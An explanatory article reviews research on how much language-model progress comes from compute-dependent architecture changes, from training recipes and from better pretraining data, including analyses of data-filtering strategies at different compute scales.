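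Earlier studies had mixed results on whether architecture affects the slope. Gundlach and colleagues cite two that found little change in slope across architectures or optimizers, and one on speech that found a steeper slope for Transformers than for LSTMs.

### Dividing compute between parameters and tokens

The paper's other scale-dependent change is the corrected balance between parameters and tokens. OpenAI's 2020 scaling-law paper (Kaplan et al.) recommended putting most of any extra compute into a larger model. The 2022 Chinchilla paper found that developers should increase parameters and tokens about equally. Later researchers traced the error in the Kaplan rule to small test models, a parameter count that left out the embeddings (the numbers that represent each token), and a fixed-length warmup period.

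Under the Kaplan rule, parameters grow with training compute C as C^0.73 and tokens as C^0.27. With the Chinchilla constants, the exponents are about 0.45 and 0.55. For a budget of 10²³ FLOP, the Kaplan rule gives a model of roughly 220 billion parameters trained on 75 billion tokens, while the Chinchilla constants give roughly 15 billion parameters and 1.1 trillion tokens.

Gundlach and colleagues calculated the resulting gain without training anything. They assumed that the Chinchilla formula for the loss is correct and used it to predict the loss of a model that follows the Kaplan rule. Then they worked out how much compute a Chinchilla-style model would need for the same loss. Their formula gives these gains:

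| Training compute (FLOP) | Gain from Chinchilla allocation |
|---|---|
| 10¹⁶ | 2.6× |
| 10¹⁹ | 1.0× |
| 10²¹ | 1.8× |
| 10²² | 3.4× |
| 10²³ | 7.3× |

The gain vanishes near 10¹⁹ FLOP because both rules recommend a model of about 250 million parameters there. Above that point the recommendations diverge, and following the Kaplan rule wastes more and more compute. The calculation applies to history only if developers followed the Kaplan rule before 2022, and for many models nobody outside the company knows whether they did.

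### Putting the gains on a timeline

To turn gains that depend on compute into progress over time, the team used the growth in training compute among notable models, about 4.1× per year. By 2023 the total comes to 3,360×:

| Source | Gain by 2023 |
|---|---|
| LSTM to Transformer with Kaplan allocation | 352× |
| Kaplan to Chinchilla allocation | 3.7× |
| Everything else | about 2.6× |
| Total | 3,360× |

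"Everything else" combines the small changes from the ablations with a factor of 2 for mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token uses only some of the model's parameters. The first two rows multiply to about 1,300, or 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

These numbers come from the latest version of the paper. An earlier version gave 6,930× for the same period and 21,400× by 2025. Many commentators, including Ho and Forethought, still quote those totals, and the ICML 2026 abstract of *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* also gives the 6,930× figure. The share due to the two scale-dependent changes has stayed near 90% across versions.

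If this is right, much of the progress that the statistical studies attributed to the passage of time came from growth in compute. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* gives an example. Suppose the Transformer is N times as efficient as the LSTM at the scale of 2018 and 10N times as efficient at the scale of 2025. Suppose also that everyone switches to Transformers in 2018 and nobody improves the algorithm again. A study that fits a yearly trend would still find a further tenfold gain between 2018 and 2025.

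Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* (2026) makes a similar comparison with the earlier totals. With compute held at 10¹⁸ FLOP, the 21,400× gain by 2025 would have been only 155×, and most of that would still have come from the Transformer. The time that efficiency takes to double would rise from about 7 months to about 13. (This also affects forecasts of what automated researchers could achieve without more hardware.)

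The 3,360× figure is rough. Ho gives the scale-dependence argument considerable weight, but objects that the experiments stop at about 10¹⁸ FLOP while the extrapolation goes to 10²³. The slopes might change over those five orders of magnitude, and even if they don't, a small error in a slope has a large effect on the total. Gundlach and colleagues varied the difference between the LSTM and Transformer slopes by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured loss at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, and the total ranged from 485× to 35,860×. The two scale-dependent changes accounted for most of the gain in every case, so that finding is more robust than the total.

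### The same history against different baselines

The choice of older method used for comparison affects the size of the gain. It also affects how quickly the gain appears to grow, but only when the gain varies with scale.

Gundlach and colleagues imagine a developer who trains the same design every year, a modern Transformer with mixture-of-experts, and only adds compute. The design's efficiency gain over an LSTM grows exponentially, at about 63% per year in the earlier version of the paper. The paper assumes a constant 2× gain over an ordinary Transformer, which uses all its parameters for every token, so growth is zero. The gain over a Transformer with Kaplan allocation grows at a rate that changes with scale.

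So knowing that efficiency will keep growing exponentially relative to an LSTM gives a forecaster no reason to expect any improvement over today's methods. The same problem affects estimates of the least compute needed to reach a fixed score. A harder score moves the comparison to a larger scale, where the method with the steeper slope has a bigger advantage.

### Other evidence on scale-dependence

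An earlier literature survey reached a similar view. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) describes how he, Jack Sanderson and others at the University of Chicago compared successive models within the GPT, BERT, LLaMA and DeepSeek families, assuming that the training data changed little between them. They called an advance "compute-independent" if it already helps small models and "compute-dependent" if it helps large models but does little for small ones, or even harms them.

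Layer normalization sped up training for the much smaller networks of 2016 and is still in use, so it counts as compute-independent. Multi-query attention reduces the memory a Transformer needs. Researchers first tested it in 2019 on small models, which had memory to spare, and its value became clear only as models grew.

The group also trained a 165-million-parameter version of GPT-2, in which layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention together gave a gain of about 3.5×. FlashAttention mainly makes the same operations run faster, so part of this gain may not be a saving in FLOP. The group estimates a gain of 10× to 50× for the Transformer itself at large scale, which is somewhat below the 77× from the slopes but of the same order.

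Josephson credits compute-dependent advances with perhaps 99% of the cumulative gain. This isn't comparable with Gundlach and colleagues' 88%. On a logarithmic scale, gains of 50× from compute-dependent advances and 3.5× from the rest would put the compute-dependent share at about 76%. The classification is also less secure than a measured slope, because the group ran experiments at only one size and otherwise relied on which methods appeared in which models. Some advances they call compute-dependent save no training compute, such as multi-query attention, whose gain they estimate at 1×.

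Mixture-of-experts may also belong with the scale-dependent changes. Gundlach and colleagues estimated a 2× gain from published comparisons but did not do a proper scaling study. Forethought points to two papers that measured how the gain changes with scale. One estimates 7× at 10²² FLOP and the other 20× at only 10²⁰ FLOP. These estimates probably can't both be right, but both papers find that the gain keeps growing with compute.

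Many earlier comparisons may have underestimated mixture-of-experts models because of how they allotted training text. A commenter on *Linkpost on the origins of algorithmic progress in AI*, a forum post announcing the paper, cites results in which a model with 1-in-8 sparsity (roughly, each token uses an eighth of the experts) had a gain of 3× but needed three times as many tokens per active parameter as an ordinary model. At 1-in-32 sparsity, the gain was 6× and the model needed six times as many tokens per active parameter. An experiment that trains both kinds of model at the ordinary model's ratio of tokens to parameters therefore underestimates the gain.

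Contests to train small models as fast as possible offer a check on the minor changes. In the NanoGPT speedrun, entrants use eight GPUs to train a model of about 124 million parameters to a fixed loss on a fixed collection of text. *Measuring the Dark Energy of AI Progress* (Gundlach, 2026) estimates a total gain of roughly 30×, or 1.61× per year. The contest began in 2024, so the yearly rate depends on the assumption that its starting point represents the methods of 2019.

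The earlier version of the paper implies almost the same rate as the speedrun, 1.58× per year, for models trained on 10¹⁸ FLOP. Gundlach himself calls the match suspiciously close. The estimates differ for the years that both cover, 2019 to 2023, when the speedrun rate implies a gain of 6.77× and the experiments imply only 2.85×. He suspects that entrants tuned their methods to the contest and that the paper left out some inventions.

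The speedrun gains were about as large for a 1.5-billion-parameter model as for a 124-million-parameter one, and if anything slightly larger for the small model. This fits the finding that most changes don't help more at larger scale. The contest doesn't include any major architectural changes, so it can't test the claim about them.

### What the unexplained gain says about data

Dividing the statistical estimate of 22,000× by the 3,360× leaves a factor of 6.5. For several reasons, this factor does not measure the contribution of better data, even though the experiments never changed the training text. If it did, data would account for about 19% of the total on a logarithmic scale.

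The gap depends heavily on numbers that have nothing to do with data. In the earlier version of the paper it was 3.2×, and it doubled when the team revised its estimate of the algorithmic gains. With the range of slopes that they tried, it could be as large as 45×, or the algorithms could explain more than the whole 22,000×. Replacing the 2× for mixture-of-experts with 7× would reduce the gap to 1.9×. (The newer mixture-of-experts methods came after the period in question, so this only illustrates how sensitive the gap is.)

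The two totals also cover different years. Gundlach and colleagues treat the 22,000× as progress from 2012 to 2023, but Ho and colleagues extrapolated it from 2014. Extending Ho and colleagues' 2.8-fold yearly saving back to 2012 would give about 80,000× and a gap of about 25× between the totals.

Algorithms that the team didn't test must also account for some of the gap. Gundlach and colleagues mention estimates of 1.68× for better tokenizers and at most 3× for data, but left both out of the total as too uncertain. Together these would come to about 5×, most of the 6.5×. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* also points to methods that made it practical for models to read longer texts. Its author found the close match in the earlier version puzzling because it left so little room for these methods, and the revised total leaves more.

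The most important problem is that both totals measure loss, not performance on tasks. If better text improves a model's mathematics but barely lowers its loss, very little of that improvement appears in the 22,000× total, or in the gap that remains after accounting for the algorithms. Even a precise gap of 6.5× would put no upper limit on what better data contributed to the abilities people care about.

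One of the paper's coauthors has publicly corrected readers who took the gap as the contribution of data. The paper doesn't claim that data must account for the gap, and it doesn't claim to explain improvements in ability more broadly. The coauthor thinks the results point to many specific changes with many specific effects on what models can do, and that these effects are hard to add up in one unit.

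## An experiment crossing each year's training recipe with each year's dataset

Developers seldom publish pairs of models that differ only in their training text or only in their training recipe, so Patel and Han (2026) trained their own for *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*. They picked one public recipe and one public text collection, or corpus, for each year from 2019 to 2025, and trained small models on combinations of the two. Some combinations never existed in practice, such as GPT-2's recipe with text that its developers could not have had in 2019, but they show how much newer text would have helped an old recipe.

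Patel had already called data the real driver of AI progress in *The sample efficiency black hole*, an essay from June 2026. He reasoned that competitors catch up with the best models within months, and that they can copy data through a model's public interface but can't copy its training tricks. The experiment tests this claim more directly, though only for pretraining.

### Seven recipes and seven corpora

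The recipes run from GPT-2's to that of OLMo-2, an open language model from the Allen Institute for AI. The experiment doesn't cover the switch from LSTMs to Transformers, which gave the largest gain that Gundlach and colleagues measured, because GPT-2 was already a Transformer.

The corpora range from OpenWebText, with about 9 billion tokens, to Ultra-FineWeb, with about 1 trillion tokens in English. To build the latter, Wang, Fu and colleagues (2025, *Ultra-FineWeb*) trained a small classifier on 600,000 examples, half good and half bad, and used it to select text from a larger web collection called FineWeb. They tested the selections by training a nearly finished model with 1 billion parameters on another 10 billion tokens, with the candidate text making up 30% of the mix. They used a classifier on the whole collection only if its selections reliably improved the model.

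Each of these checks took about 110 GPU-hours. That is more than five times the compute used to train the largest model in Patel and Han's experiment, based on the time Wang and colleagues give for an ordinary training run. A compute-equivalent gain doesn't include this compute or the compute used in the experiments behind a new recipe.

Patel and Han trained models with compute budgets from 10¹⁷ to 10¹⁹ FLOP. At 10¹⁹ FLOP, a model with 250 million parameters, about the compute-optimal size under the Chinchilla constants, can train on roughly 7 billion tokens. OpenWebText is large enough to supply these without repetition. The comparison therefore mostly measures the quality of the text per token, and the hundredfold difference in size between the oldest and newest corpora hardly matters.

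All the models use the same tokenizer, so the measured gains exclude improvements in tokenizers. Like Gundlach and colleagues, Patel and Han tuned the learning rate. They also trained with more than one random seed. The seed determines a model's initial parameters and the order of its training text, so two models with the same recipe and corpus can get different scores by chance. For the same reason, *DataDecide* (2025), a study of how well small training runs predict the best corpus for larger ones, used three seeds even for its largest models.

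### A test score in place of loss

Gundlach and colleagues could compare losses because they trained all their models on the same text. Patel and Han trained theirs on different datasets, and a model tends to have a lower loss on text that resembles its training data, so they compared scores on OLMES, a standard procedure for running ten multiple-choice tests.

*OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) uses tests of science, common sense and factual knowledge, including MMLU. Most questions have two to five possible answers, and random guessing would average about 33%. On these tests, Pythia-1B, a public model with a billion parameters, averages 49.0% and Llama3-70B averages 88.4%. Patel and Han's models are small enough that their scores probably lie in a fairly narrow band above chance.

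Models this small usually can't answer a multiple-choice question by naming a letter. Gu and colleagues found that one model with 7 billion parameters learned to do so only after about 400 billion training tokens. OLMES therefore also computes the probability that a model gives to the text of each possible answer when it follows the question, and counts the most probable answer as the model's choice. For most of the tests, it first corrects these probabilities for the answer's length or for how common the answer is in general. The model gets the better of its two scores. This is a sensible way to measure weak models, but it also lets a small model gain points just by becoming familiar with the kind of text found in textbooks and quizzes.

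### Reading a multiplier off the curves

To measure the gain from better data, a researcher keeps the training recipe fixed, plots scores against the logarithm of compute for each of two datasets, and finds the horizontal distance between the curves.

Suppose the model trained on the old corpus scores 40% at 10¹⁹ FLOP, and the curve for the new corpus passes 40% at 8.3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Dividing the first budget by the second gives a gain of 12. The researcher could instead take the new corpus's score at 10¹⁹ FLOP and find the budget at which the old corpus would match it, but that would mean extending the old curve to 1.2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, well beyond any model in the experiment. The two methods give the same gain only if the curves are parallel.

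Small errors in the score cause large errors in the multiplier. If tenfold compute adds 5 points, a one-point error changes the multiplier by a factor of 10^(1/5), or about 1.6, which is as large as one year's progress in the results.

| Change from 2019 to 2025 | Gain at 10¹⁹ FLOP | Gain per year |
|---|---|---|
| Corpus only | 12.0× | 1.51× |
| Recipe only | 3.7× | 1.24× |
| Both | about 15× | 1.57× |

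On a logarithmic scale, the gain from data is 1.9 times the gain from recipes. This is the fairer comparison because successive gains multiply. Patel and Han instead divide the gain from data (12.0) by the gain from recipes (3.7) and report 3.24 times more gain from data. That ratio makes the difference look larger than it is.

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* separately estimates a similar rate for recipes. It says that, apart from the well-tuned Transformer itself, new ideas have probably made training less than 10 times as efficient since 2018, a gain of about 30% per year. This estimate is a judgment based on the literature, so the agreement is encouraging but not strong confirmation.

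The joint rate of 1.57× per year is much lower than the roughly 3× per year that Ho and colleagues estimated from published models. Over six years, the first compounds to 15× and the second to more than 700×. Some of the difference could come from gains that appear only at larger scale, and some from private text and methods that Patel and Han could not test. The 3× estimate may also be too high, which would fit Whitfill's argument about selection bias.

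### Whether the two gains are independent

Patel and Han describe the gains from data and recipes as mostly independent. Their evidence is that a linear model, which adds a fixed number of points for each recipe to a fixed number for each corpus, explains 88% of the variance in OLMES scores.

But independent gains in compute should multiply, and 12.0 times 3.7 is about 44. The measured joint gain is only about 15×, or 1.57× per year over six years. Reaching 44× would require 1.88× per year, which is a big difference even with noisy scores.

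Scores can be nearly additive while compute gains fall this far short. Suppose that tenfold compute adds 5 points to the score, whatever the recipe and corpus. The 12.0-fold gain from data is then worth 5 × log₁₀ 12.0, or 5.4 points. The gain from recipes is worth 2.8 points and the joint gain 5.9. Compared with the 2019 recipe on the 2019 corpus, the scores are:

| | 2019 corpus | 2025 corpus |
|---|---|---|
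| 2019 recipe | 0 | +5.4 |
| 2025 recipe | +2.8 | +5.9 |

The new recipe adds 2.8 points with the old corpus but only 0.5 with the new one. An additive model has to use a single number for both cases, and the best choice is the average, about 1.7 points. For the new corpus the average is about 4.2 points. With these averages, the model is off by only about 0.6 points in each of the four cells, and it explains 94% of the variance. So 88% is quite compatible with a joint gain that is a third of the product. (The real experiment has more recipes and corpora, and noise as well, so the two percentages aren't directly comparable.)

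Most of the variance comes from the large differences between good and bad corpora, which an additive model captures easily. We can learn little from that fit about the one cell that determines the joint gain.

A curve that gets steeper with compute could also make the joint gain smaller than the product, even if the scores were perfectly additive. But it would have to steepen implausibly fast. Going from 12 to 15 times the compute would have to add as many points as going from 1 to 3.7 times, which requires a slope about six times as steep. Some real overlap between the two gains, or error in the estimates, seems more likely. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among changes to algorithms alone.

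Because the gains overlap, the credit for each depends on which one comes first. The Shapley rule averages over both orders:

| Order | Credit to the recipe | Credit to the data |
|---|---|---|
| Recipe first | 3.7× (48%) | 4.0× (52%) |
| Data first | 1.2× (8%) | 12.0× (92%) |
| Average of the logarithms | 2.1× (28%) | 7.0× (72%) |

This split is calculated from Patel and Han's three results, not reported by them, and it assumes that the separate gains of 12.0× and 3.7× both start from the 2019 recipe and the 2019 corpus. Under that assumption, data gets more of the credit in either order, but only slightly more if the recipe comes first. The averages in the last row are those from the additive model, converted back into compute without the rounding.

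For a developer who already has the 2025 corpus, six years of public work on training recipes would reduce the compute needed at this scale by a factor of only 1.2.

### Recipes that make large runs possible

Patel and Han argue that most work on recipes was still worthwhile, because its main contribution may have been to make larger amounts of compute usable at all, rather than to reach the same score with less compute. As developers use more parameters, longer texts and more processors, training can become unstable, run out of memory or become very slow. Small models don't have these problems, so an experiment with small models can't measure how well a recipe prevents them.

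*Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* (2026), an essay that Patel and Han link to, develops this argument, using QK-norm as one example. For each token, a Transformer computes a score for every earlier token and uses an exponential function to turn the scores into weights. During training, the scores can grow until small differences between them become enormous, and eventually the numbers overflow. Larger models add up more terms to compute each score, so the danger increases with size. QK-norm prevents this by normalizing the vectors that go into each score. According to the essay, this barely changes the loss of a small model but is vital for training a large one.

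An experiment at 10¹⁹ FLOP would measure a gain of about 1× from QK-norm. At a scale where the older recipe fails completely, QK-norm's gain has no finite value, because adding compute would not let the older recipe catch up.

Other improvements, such as FlashAttention, save time or memory in ways that a FLOP count doesn't measure. Grouped-query attention reduces how much stored information a model has to read for each token it generates, which made much longer texts practical. Mixture-of-experts has made much larger models practical. *Architecture Research as Addressing Constraints to Scaling* puts the largest ordinary models in the hundreds of billions of parameters and the largest mixture-of-experts models at about 10 trillion.

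The argument is plausible, but it's hard to test with small experiments, and some of its examples may be overstated. A companion essay, *Scaling is Subtler than it Seems* (2026), argues that developers could scale only once they had Adam-family optimizers, and that plain SGD with momentum was not good enough. Gundlach and colleagues measured a gain of only 1.67× from switching from SGD to AdamW, and the gain hardly grew with scale. Their largest Transformer had 29 million parameters, so either SGD's problems begin at larger sizes or the optimizer mattered less than the essay suggests.

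Still, 3.7× may understate what recipes contributed, because the experiment misses almost all of the effect of the two scale-dependent changes that make up most of Gundlach and colleagues' total. Every recipe already uses the Transformer, and the corrected balance between parameters and tokens saves almost no compute at 10¹⁹ FLOP.

The gain from data may also differ at larger scale. Patel and Han suspect that small models benefit more from careful filtering because they have little capacity to waste on junk. If they are right, the share due to data would fall for larger models and the share due to recipes would rise. In a small example from Wang and colleagues, a heavily filtered version of FineWeb did better than ordinary FineWeb on one test with 8 billion training tokens, but ordinary FineWeb did better on that test and several others with 380 billion.

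### What the tests reward

Measuring progress by a test score instead of loss probably makes data look more important, since better text can improve performance on tasks while barely lowering the loss. A forum comment, *I don’t think it helps support the idea that it’s data and not algorithms*, had already raised this point about Gundlach and colleagues' results.

The 12.0× gain could also partly reflect how well the newest corpus suits the OLMES tests. Wang and colleagues selected text by whether it improved a model's test results, and they illustrate the problem of checking data with tests that include HellaSwag, Winogrande and PIQA, all of which are part of OLMES. Their classifier also learned from textbooks and question-and-answer data as examples of good text. The gain is still useful, since developers want models that can answer questions, but it might be smaller on tests that nobody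 had in mind when filtering.

Loss on a fixed text is a possible alternative, even for comparing models trained on different data. According to OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence* (November 2026), the company has tracked pretraining for years by measuring perplexity on text it keeps out of training. The log-perplexity, which is the loss, was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5 and about 0.91 for GPT-4, and is below 0.8 for recent models. The company's chief scientist argues that this measure is likely to stay informative, whereas most benchmarks become too easy for models within a few years.

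But OpenAI's text comes from its own codebase, so adding more code to the training data would probably lower the loss even if the model got no better at anything else. The newsletter post *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* points out that tokenizers and datasets also affect the loss, which makes it hard to compare results between developers. Patel and Han's shared tokenizer removes differences between tokenizers, but a fixed text would still favor whichever corpus resembles it most, which is why they avoided loss.

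A fairly easy check would be to measure the experiment's models' loss on several kinds of text that none of the seven corpora contain, such as private code, unpublished fiction and recent news. If the models trained on newer corpora still did better by a similar margin on all of them, the objection to OLMES would be much weaker.

### One recipe and one corpus per year

The result also depends on which recipe and corpus represent each year. There is only one of each per year, so the experiment can't distinguish a good year for the field from a good choice for that year. Patel and Han report anomalous results for the Pile, a corpus that combines web pages with books, scientific papers and code, and for the recipe of GPT-NeoX, an open model from 2022. A corpus with a lot of code or scientific writing may be better or worse than its OLMES score suggests, because OLMES has no programming tests.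 An odd result in the middle of the period has little effect on a direct comparison of 2019 with 2025, but it makes the year-by-year path less reliable. An unrepresentative first or last corpus would directly affect the headline number.

The experiment also used only public recipes and corpora. Leading companies may have had better text than OpenWebText in 2019 and better text than Ultra-FineWeb in 2025, and the experiment can't show in which year the gap was larger. Patel and Han did not test synthetic data, which these companies use widely. They consider it crucial to find out whether synthetic data can extend a corpus without making models worse.

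The period ends just before pretraining at OpenAI seems to have sped up. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, examine figures OpenAI published for 13 models. Log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 per year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 per year after that, roughly seven times as fast. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* notes that the company's held-out text is small and that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes about AI and compute, worries that the curve's shape is a measurement artifact. The curve also combines the effects of compute, data and training recipes. But if the acceleration is real, a rate of 1.57× per year from public methods up to 2025 is a poor guide to what leading developers are achieving now.

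## Whether gains from data selection last as compute grows

Patel and Han measured their 12.0-fold gain from newer text at 10¹⁹ FLOP. The largest pretraining runs use about 50 million times as much compute, roughly 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, according to an estimate cited in *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026). Much of the work on newer corpora is deciding which web pages to leave out, and leaving text out does more harm as models need more of it. A gain from strict selection could therefore shrink, or even reverse, at compute levels far below those of the largest runs.

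### From web pages to training text

Most large public corpora start from Common Crawl, a free archive of web pages. A program extracts the readable text from each page's HTML. Simple rules then drop pages that come from unwanted addresses, are in the wrong language, or contain repetitive text. Two of these corpora, FineWeb and Dolma, were also filtered for boilerplate, toxic language and personal information, as *TBDFiltering* (2026) describes. Deduplication removes copies and near-copies. Finally, a small classifier scores every remaining document, and the developer keeps the highest-scoring ones.

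These steps discard nearly everything. Mohri and colleagues ran the filters of DCLM, a public project for comparing ways of selecting text, on a random sample of Common Crawl:

| Filter | Share of tokens left |
|---|---|
| At least two common English words, such as "the" or "of" | 50.4% |
| No excessive repetition | 45.3% |
| English only | 28.2% |
| These and similar rules together (RefinedWeb) | 13% |
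| RefinedWeb plus deduplication and a quality classifier (DCLM-Baseline) | 2.1% |

To build the classifier, a developer collects a small set of trusted documents, such as textbooks or good answers to questions, and trains the classifier to tell them from ordinary web pages. Nait Saada, Bethune and colleagues (2025), in *Removing Noise, not Finding Gold*, point out that this doesn't select the pages most like the trusted set. An ideal classifier gives document x the score

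s(x) = p_T(x) / (p_T(x) + p_W(x))

where p_T is how common such a document is in the trusted set and p_W how common it is on the web. Suppose one kind of page makes up 2% of the trusted set and 1% of the web, and another makes up 0.5% and 0.05%. The first is four times as common in the trusted set, but its score is only 0.67, while the second scores 0.91. The classifier favors whatever is unlike the ordinary web, so most of its work is removing junk.

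As a result, whether a filter seems to help can depend on the measure used. Nait Saada and colleagues trained models with 350 million parameters on increasingly strict selections of data. Scores on ARC-Easy, a test of school science, mostly rose as the selection got stricter. But for several trusted sets, the loss on the trusted set itself fell at first and then rose, and with the strictest selections it could end up worse than with no classifier.

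### Running short of good text

DCLM-Baseline contains about 3.8 trillion tokens. By the common rule of 20 tokens per parameter, a model with 1 trillion parameters needs 20 trillion tokens, or more than five passes (epochs) through the corpus. Training it would take about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, less than the largest runs already use. Each pass over the same text improves a model less than the one before, and Muennighoff and colleagues found that the returns start to diminish after about four passes.

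The idea that the right filter depends on the compute budget goes back to *Scaling Laws for Data Filtering* (Goyal, Maini and colleagues, 2024). The experiments used CLIP models, which learn to match images with captions, and a pool of 128 million image-caption pairs. A popular filter kept the best 10%. After 128 million training examples, counting repeats, the model trained on the filtered pool scored 7.5 percentage points higher on average over 18 tasks than the model trained on the unfiltered pool. After about 450 million examples, the unfiltered model was ahead. By then the filtered model had trained on each of its pairs more than 30 times, and the unfiltered model only three or four times.

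Their explanation starts from the usual power law for a model's error after n examples, y = a·n^b + d, where b is negative and a value further from zero means more useful data. They then assume that b weakens each time the model sees the same example:

b_(k+1) = b·(1/2)^(k/τ)

Here k is the number of earlier viewings and τ is a half-life. If τ were 4, an example would have half its original b at the fifth viewing. A strictly filtered pool starts with a better b, but its examples reach each half-life after less training. At some compute budget, worse examples that the model hasn't seen therefore become more useful than good ones it has seen many times.

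The exact crossing point probably doesn't carry over to language models. CLIP learns by comparing the examples in a batch with one another, so a pool ten times larger offers a hundred times as many comparisons. Goyal and colleagues warn that the crossing point might come much later with a larger pool.

### Training on everything

*A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* takes the argument to its limit and asks whether language models need filters at all, given enough compute. For each dataset D, Mohri and colleagues look for the lowest loss that any model size M and number of training steps N can reach:

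L*(D) = min over M and N of the loss

This formula has no term for the budget, so it doesn't measure how much compute a filter saves. The study couldn't train models on all of Common Crawl, so it drew random samples of 670 million to 10 billion tokens and filtered each one, which kept the proportions intact. The models had 15 million to 7 billion parameters. Their loss was averaged over collections of ordinary web text, educational web text and synthetic textbooks.

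On the smallest sample, the unfiltered text gave the best results if the model was large enough and trained for long enough. The 15-million-parameter model did better on the English-only, repetition, stop-word and RefinedWeb selections than on the unfiltered text, with no sign that this would change. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered text than on any of the five filtered selections. Results on multiple-choice tests were noisier but followed roughly the same pattern.

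Large models even tolerated deliberately scrambled text. Mohri and colleagues took additional web documents, shuffled the words in each, and mixed them into the sample. The 330-million-parameter model did worse at first, but after about 11 billion tokens of training it had a lower loss than without the shuffled documents, except when these outnumbered the real ones eight to one. Shuffled text still contains some information, since a shuffled sentence about the capital of France still has "France" and "Paris" close together. Text that looks reliable but is wrong should do lasting damage, but a small check of documents related to exam questions found far more that supported the right answer than contradicted it.

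The compute needed for unfiltered text to outperform filtered text rises steeply with the size of the sample. To beat the best RefinedWeb result, a model with 1 billion parameters needed about one pass over 670 million unfiltered tokens, three over 2 billion and ten over 10 billion. The largest sample was 15 times the size of the smallest but required 150 times as many training tokens. Larger models need fewer passes. Combining these trends, Mohri and colleagues project that raw Common Crawl, at 240 trillion tokens, would overtake RefinedWeb at around 10³⁰ FLOP, which is 2,000 times the compute of today's largest runs and ten times one forecast for 2030.

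They reached this figure in two ways, by fixing tokens per parameter at 600 and by fixing passes over the data at four. The budgets agree, but they would train very different models. At 600 tokens per parameter, 10³⁰ FLOP would train a model with about 17 trillion parameters on some 42 passes over Common Crawl. With four passes, it would train a model with about 170 trillion parameters.

There is good evidence that unfiltered text outperforms filtered text in small samples, but the projection to larger amounts of compute is much weaker. No run took more than about three days on eight processors, or roughly 10²¹ FLOP, so the extrapolation covers nine orders of magnitude. The projection compares raw text only with RefinedWeb, and developers have had stricter filters for years. Random samples also contain fewer duplicates than the full archive.

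The small samples also put filters at a severe disadvantage. RefinedWeb keeps 13% of the 670 million tokens, or about 87 million, which is less than a tenth of a token per parameter for the 1-billion-parameter model. DCLM-Baseline keeps 2.1%, or only 14 million. When Mohri and colleagues repeated the DCLM-Baseline comparison with 100 million filtered tokens, the unfiltered sample still did better, but that is still very little text for a model of that size. So the experiment shows what happens once a model has used up its filtered text. It gives little reason to stop filtering while good text remains, and Mohri and colleagues expect filters to stay important wherever compute is the bottleneck.

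### How strict the filter should be

Repetition may not be the only reason to loosen a filter. Mizrahi and colleagues (2025) found in *Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* that the best filter was looser for larger models, even with a single pass over the data. They trained more than 500 models, using up to about 6 × 10²¹ FLOP each, and fitted scaling laws to the results. For one method of ranking documents, they compared keeping the top 3%, 10%, 30% and 100% of tokens.

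They ran the comparison on two pools. DCLM-RefinedWeb has 24 trillion tokens of web text that has already passed the RefinedWeb rules, so "unfiltered" in this study means what counts as filtered in Mohri and colleagues' work. Nemotron-CC has 6.3 trillion tokens, of which 1.9 trillion are synthetic rewrites of web pages. If F is the best percentage to keep and C is training compute, the fits are

F = 0.006·C^0.14 for DCLM-RefinedWeb

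F = 0.00004·C^0.25 for Nemotron-CC

The first formula raises compute to the power 0.14 and multiplies the result by 0.006. At 10¹⁹ FLOP this gives about 457 × 0.006, or 2.7, so the developer should keep roughly the top 3% of the text. At 10²³ FLOP it gives about 1,660 × 0.006, or 10, so the developer should keep the top 10%. The best share to keep therefore grows less than fourfold when compute grows 10,000-fold. On Nemotron-CC it rises faster, from about 2% to 22% over the same range.

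A shortage of text can't explain this. Models in the study did best with 10 to 12 tokens per parameter, so a run of 10²³ FLOP needs about 430 billion tokens, less than the 720 billion that the top 3% of DCLM-RefinedWeb would supply. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that larger models can learn from noisier, more varied text that smaller ones can't use. This fits Patel and Han's suspicion that small models benefit more from careful filtering.

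The exponents are rough. Mizrahi and colleagues tested only four rates, and the values at 10²³ FLOP are extrapolated from smaller runs. On Nemotron-CC, at least, the switch from the top 3% to the top 10% occurs within the range of their runs. The Nemotron-CC formula reaches 100% at about 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP and makes no sense above that. The DCLM-RefinedWeb formula reaches 100% near 10³⁰ FLOP, where Mohri and colleagues expect raw text to overtake RefinedWeb. However, changing the exponent by 0.01 would move this point by a factor of a hundred or more.

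How a developer spends the extra compute also matters. When a model fixed at 6.6 billion parameters was trained on more and more Nemotron-CC tokens, the exponent fell to 0.13, and the best rate stayed below 30% up to 10²⁴ FLOP. Companies often train small models on very large amounts of text because such models are cheap to run, and a strict filter should stay useful for longer with these models.

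### When repeating good text works better

Developers of models in languages other than English already face the shortage. In *Repetition over Diversity*, Aynetdinov, Haller and Akbik (2026) started with about 500 million German web documents and used three classifiers to select those that were coherent, informative and educational. About 5% met all three criteria, totaling 28 billion tokens. They then trained models with 350 million parameters on 100 billion tokens, making either about 3.6 passes over the selected documents or one pass over a random selection of web text.

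The repeated corpus averaged 39.2% on six tests, against 34.4% for the random selection. It also beat the 37.6% scored by a schedule that spent the first half of training on random text and the second half on the good corpus. The advantage persisted after seven passes. Repetition didn't make up for poor filtering, since another team's selection scored 33.1% after 4.8 passes, slightly worse than random text.

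These results seem to contradict Mohri and colleagues', but the two experiments cover very different conditions. The German corpus has 80 unique tokens per model parameter, about 900 times the ratio for the 1-billion-parameter model trained on the smallest RefinedWeb sample. The German runs also used only about 2 × 10²⁰ FLOP, and Mizrahi and colleagues' formulas give 4 to 5% as the share of text to keep at that scale. Aynetdinov and colleagues cite a similar English result by Fang and colleagues, in which up to ten passes over a strictly filtered corpus could beat one pass over an unfiltered corpus ten times as large. Strict filtering seems to keep its advantage as long as good text is plentiful relative to model size.

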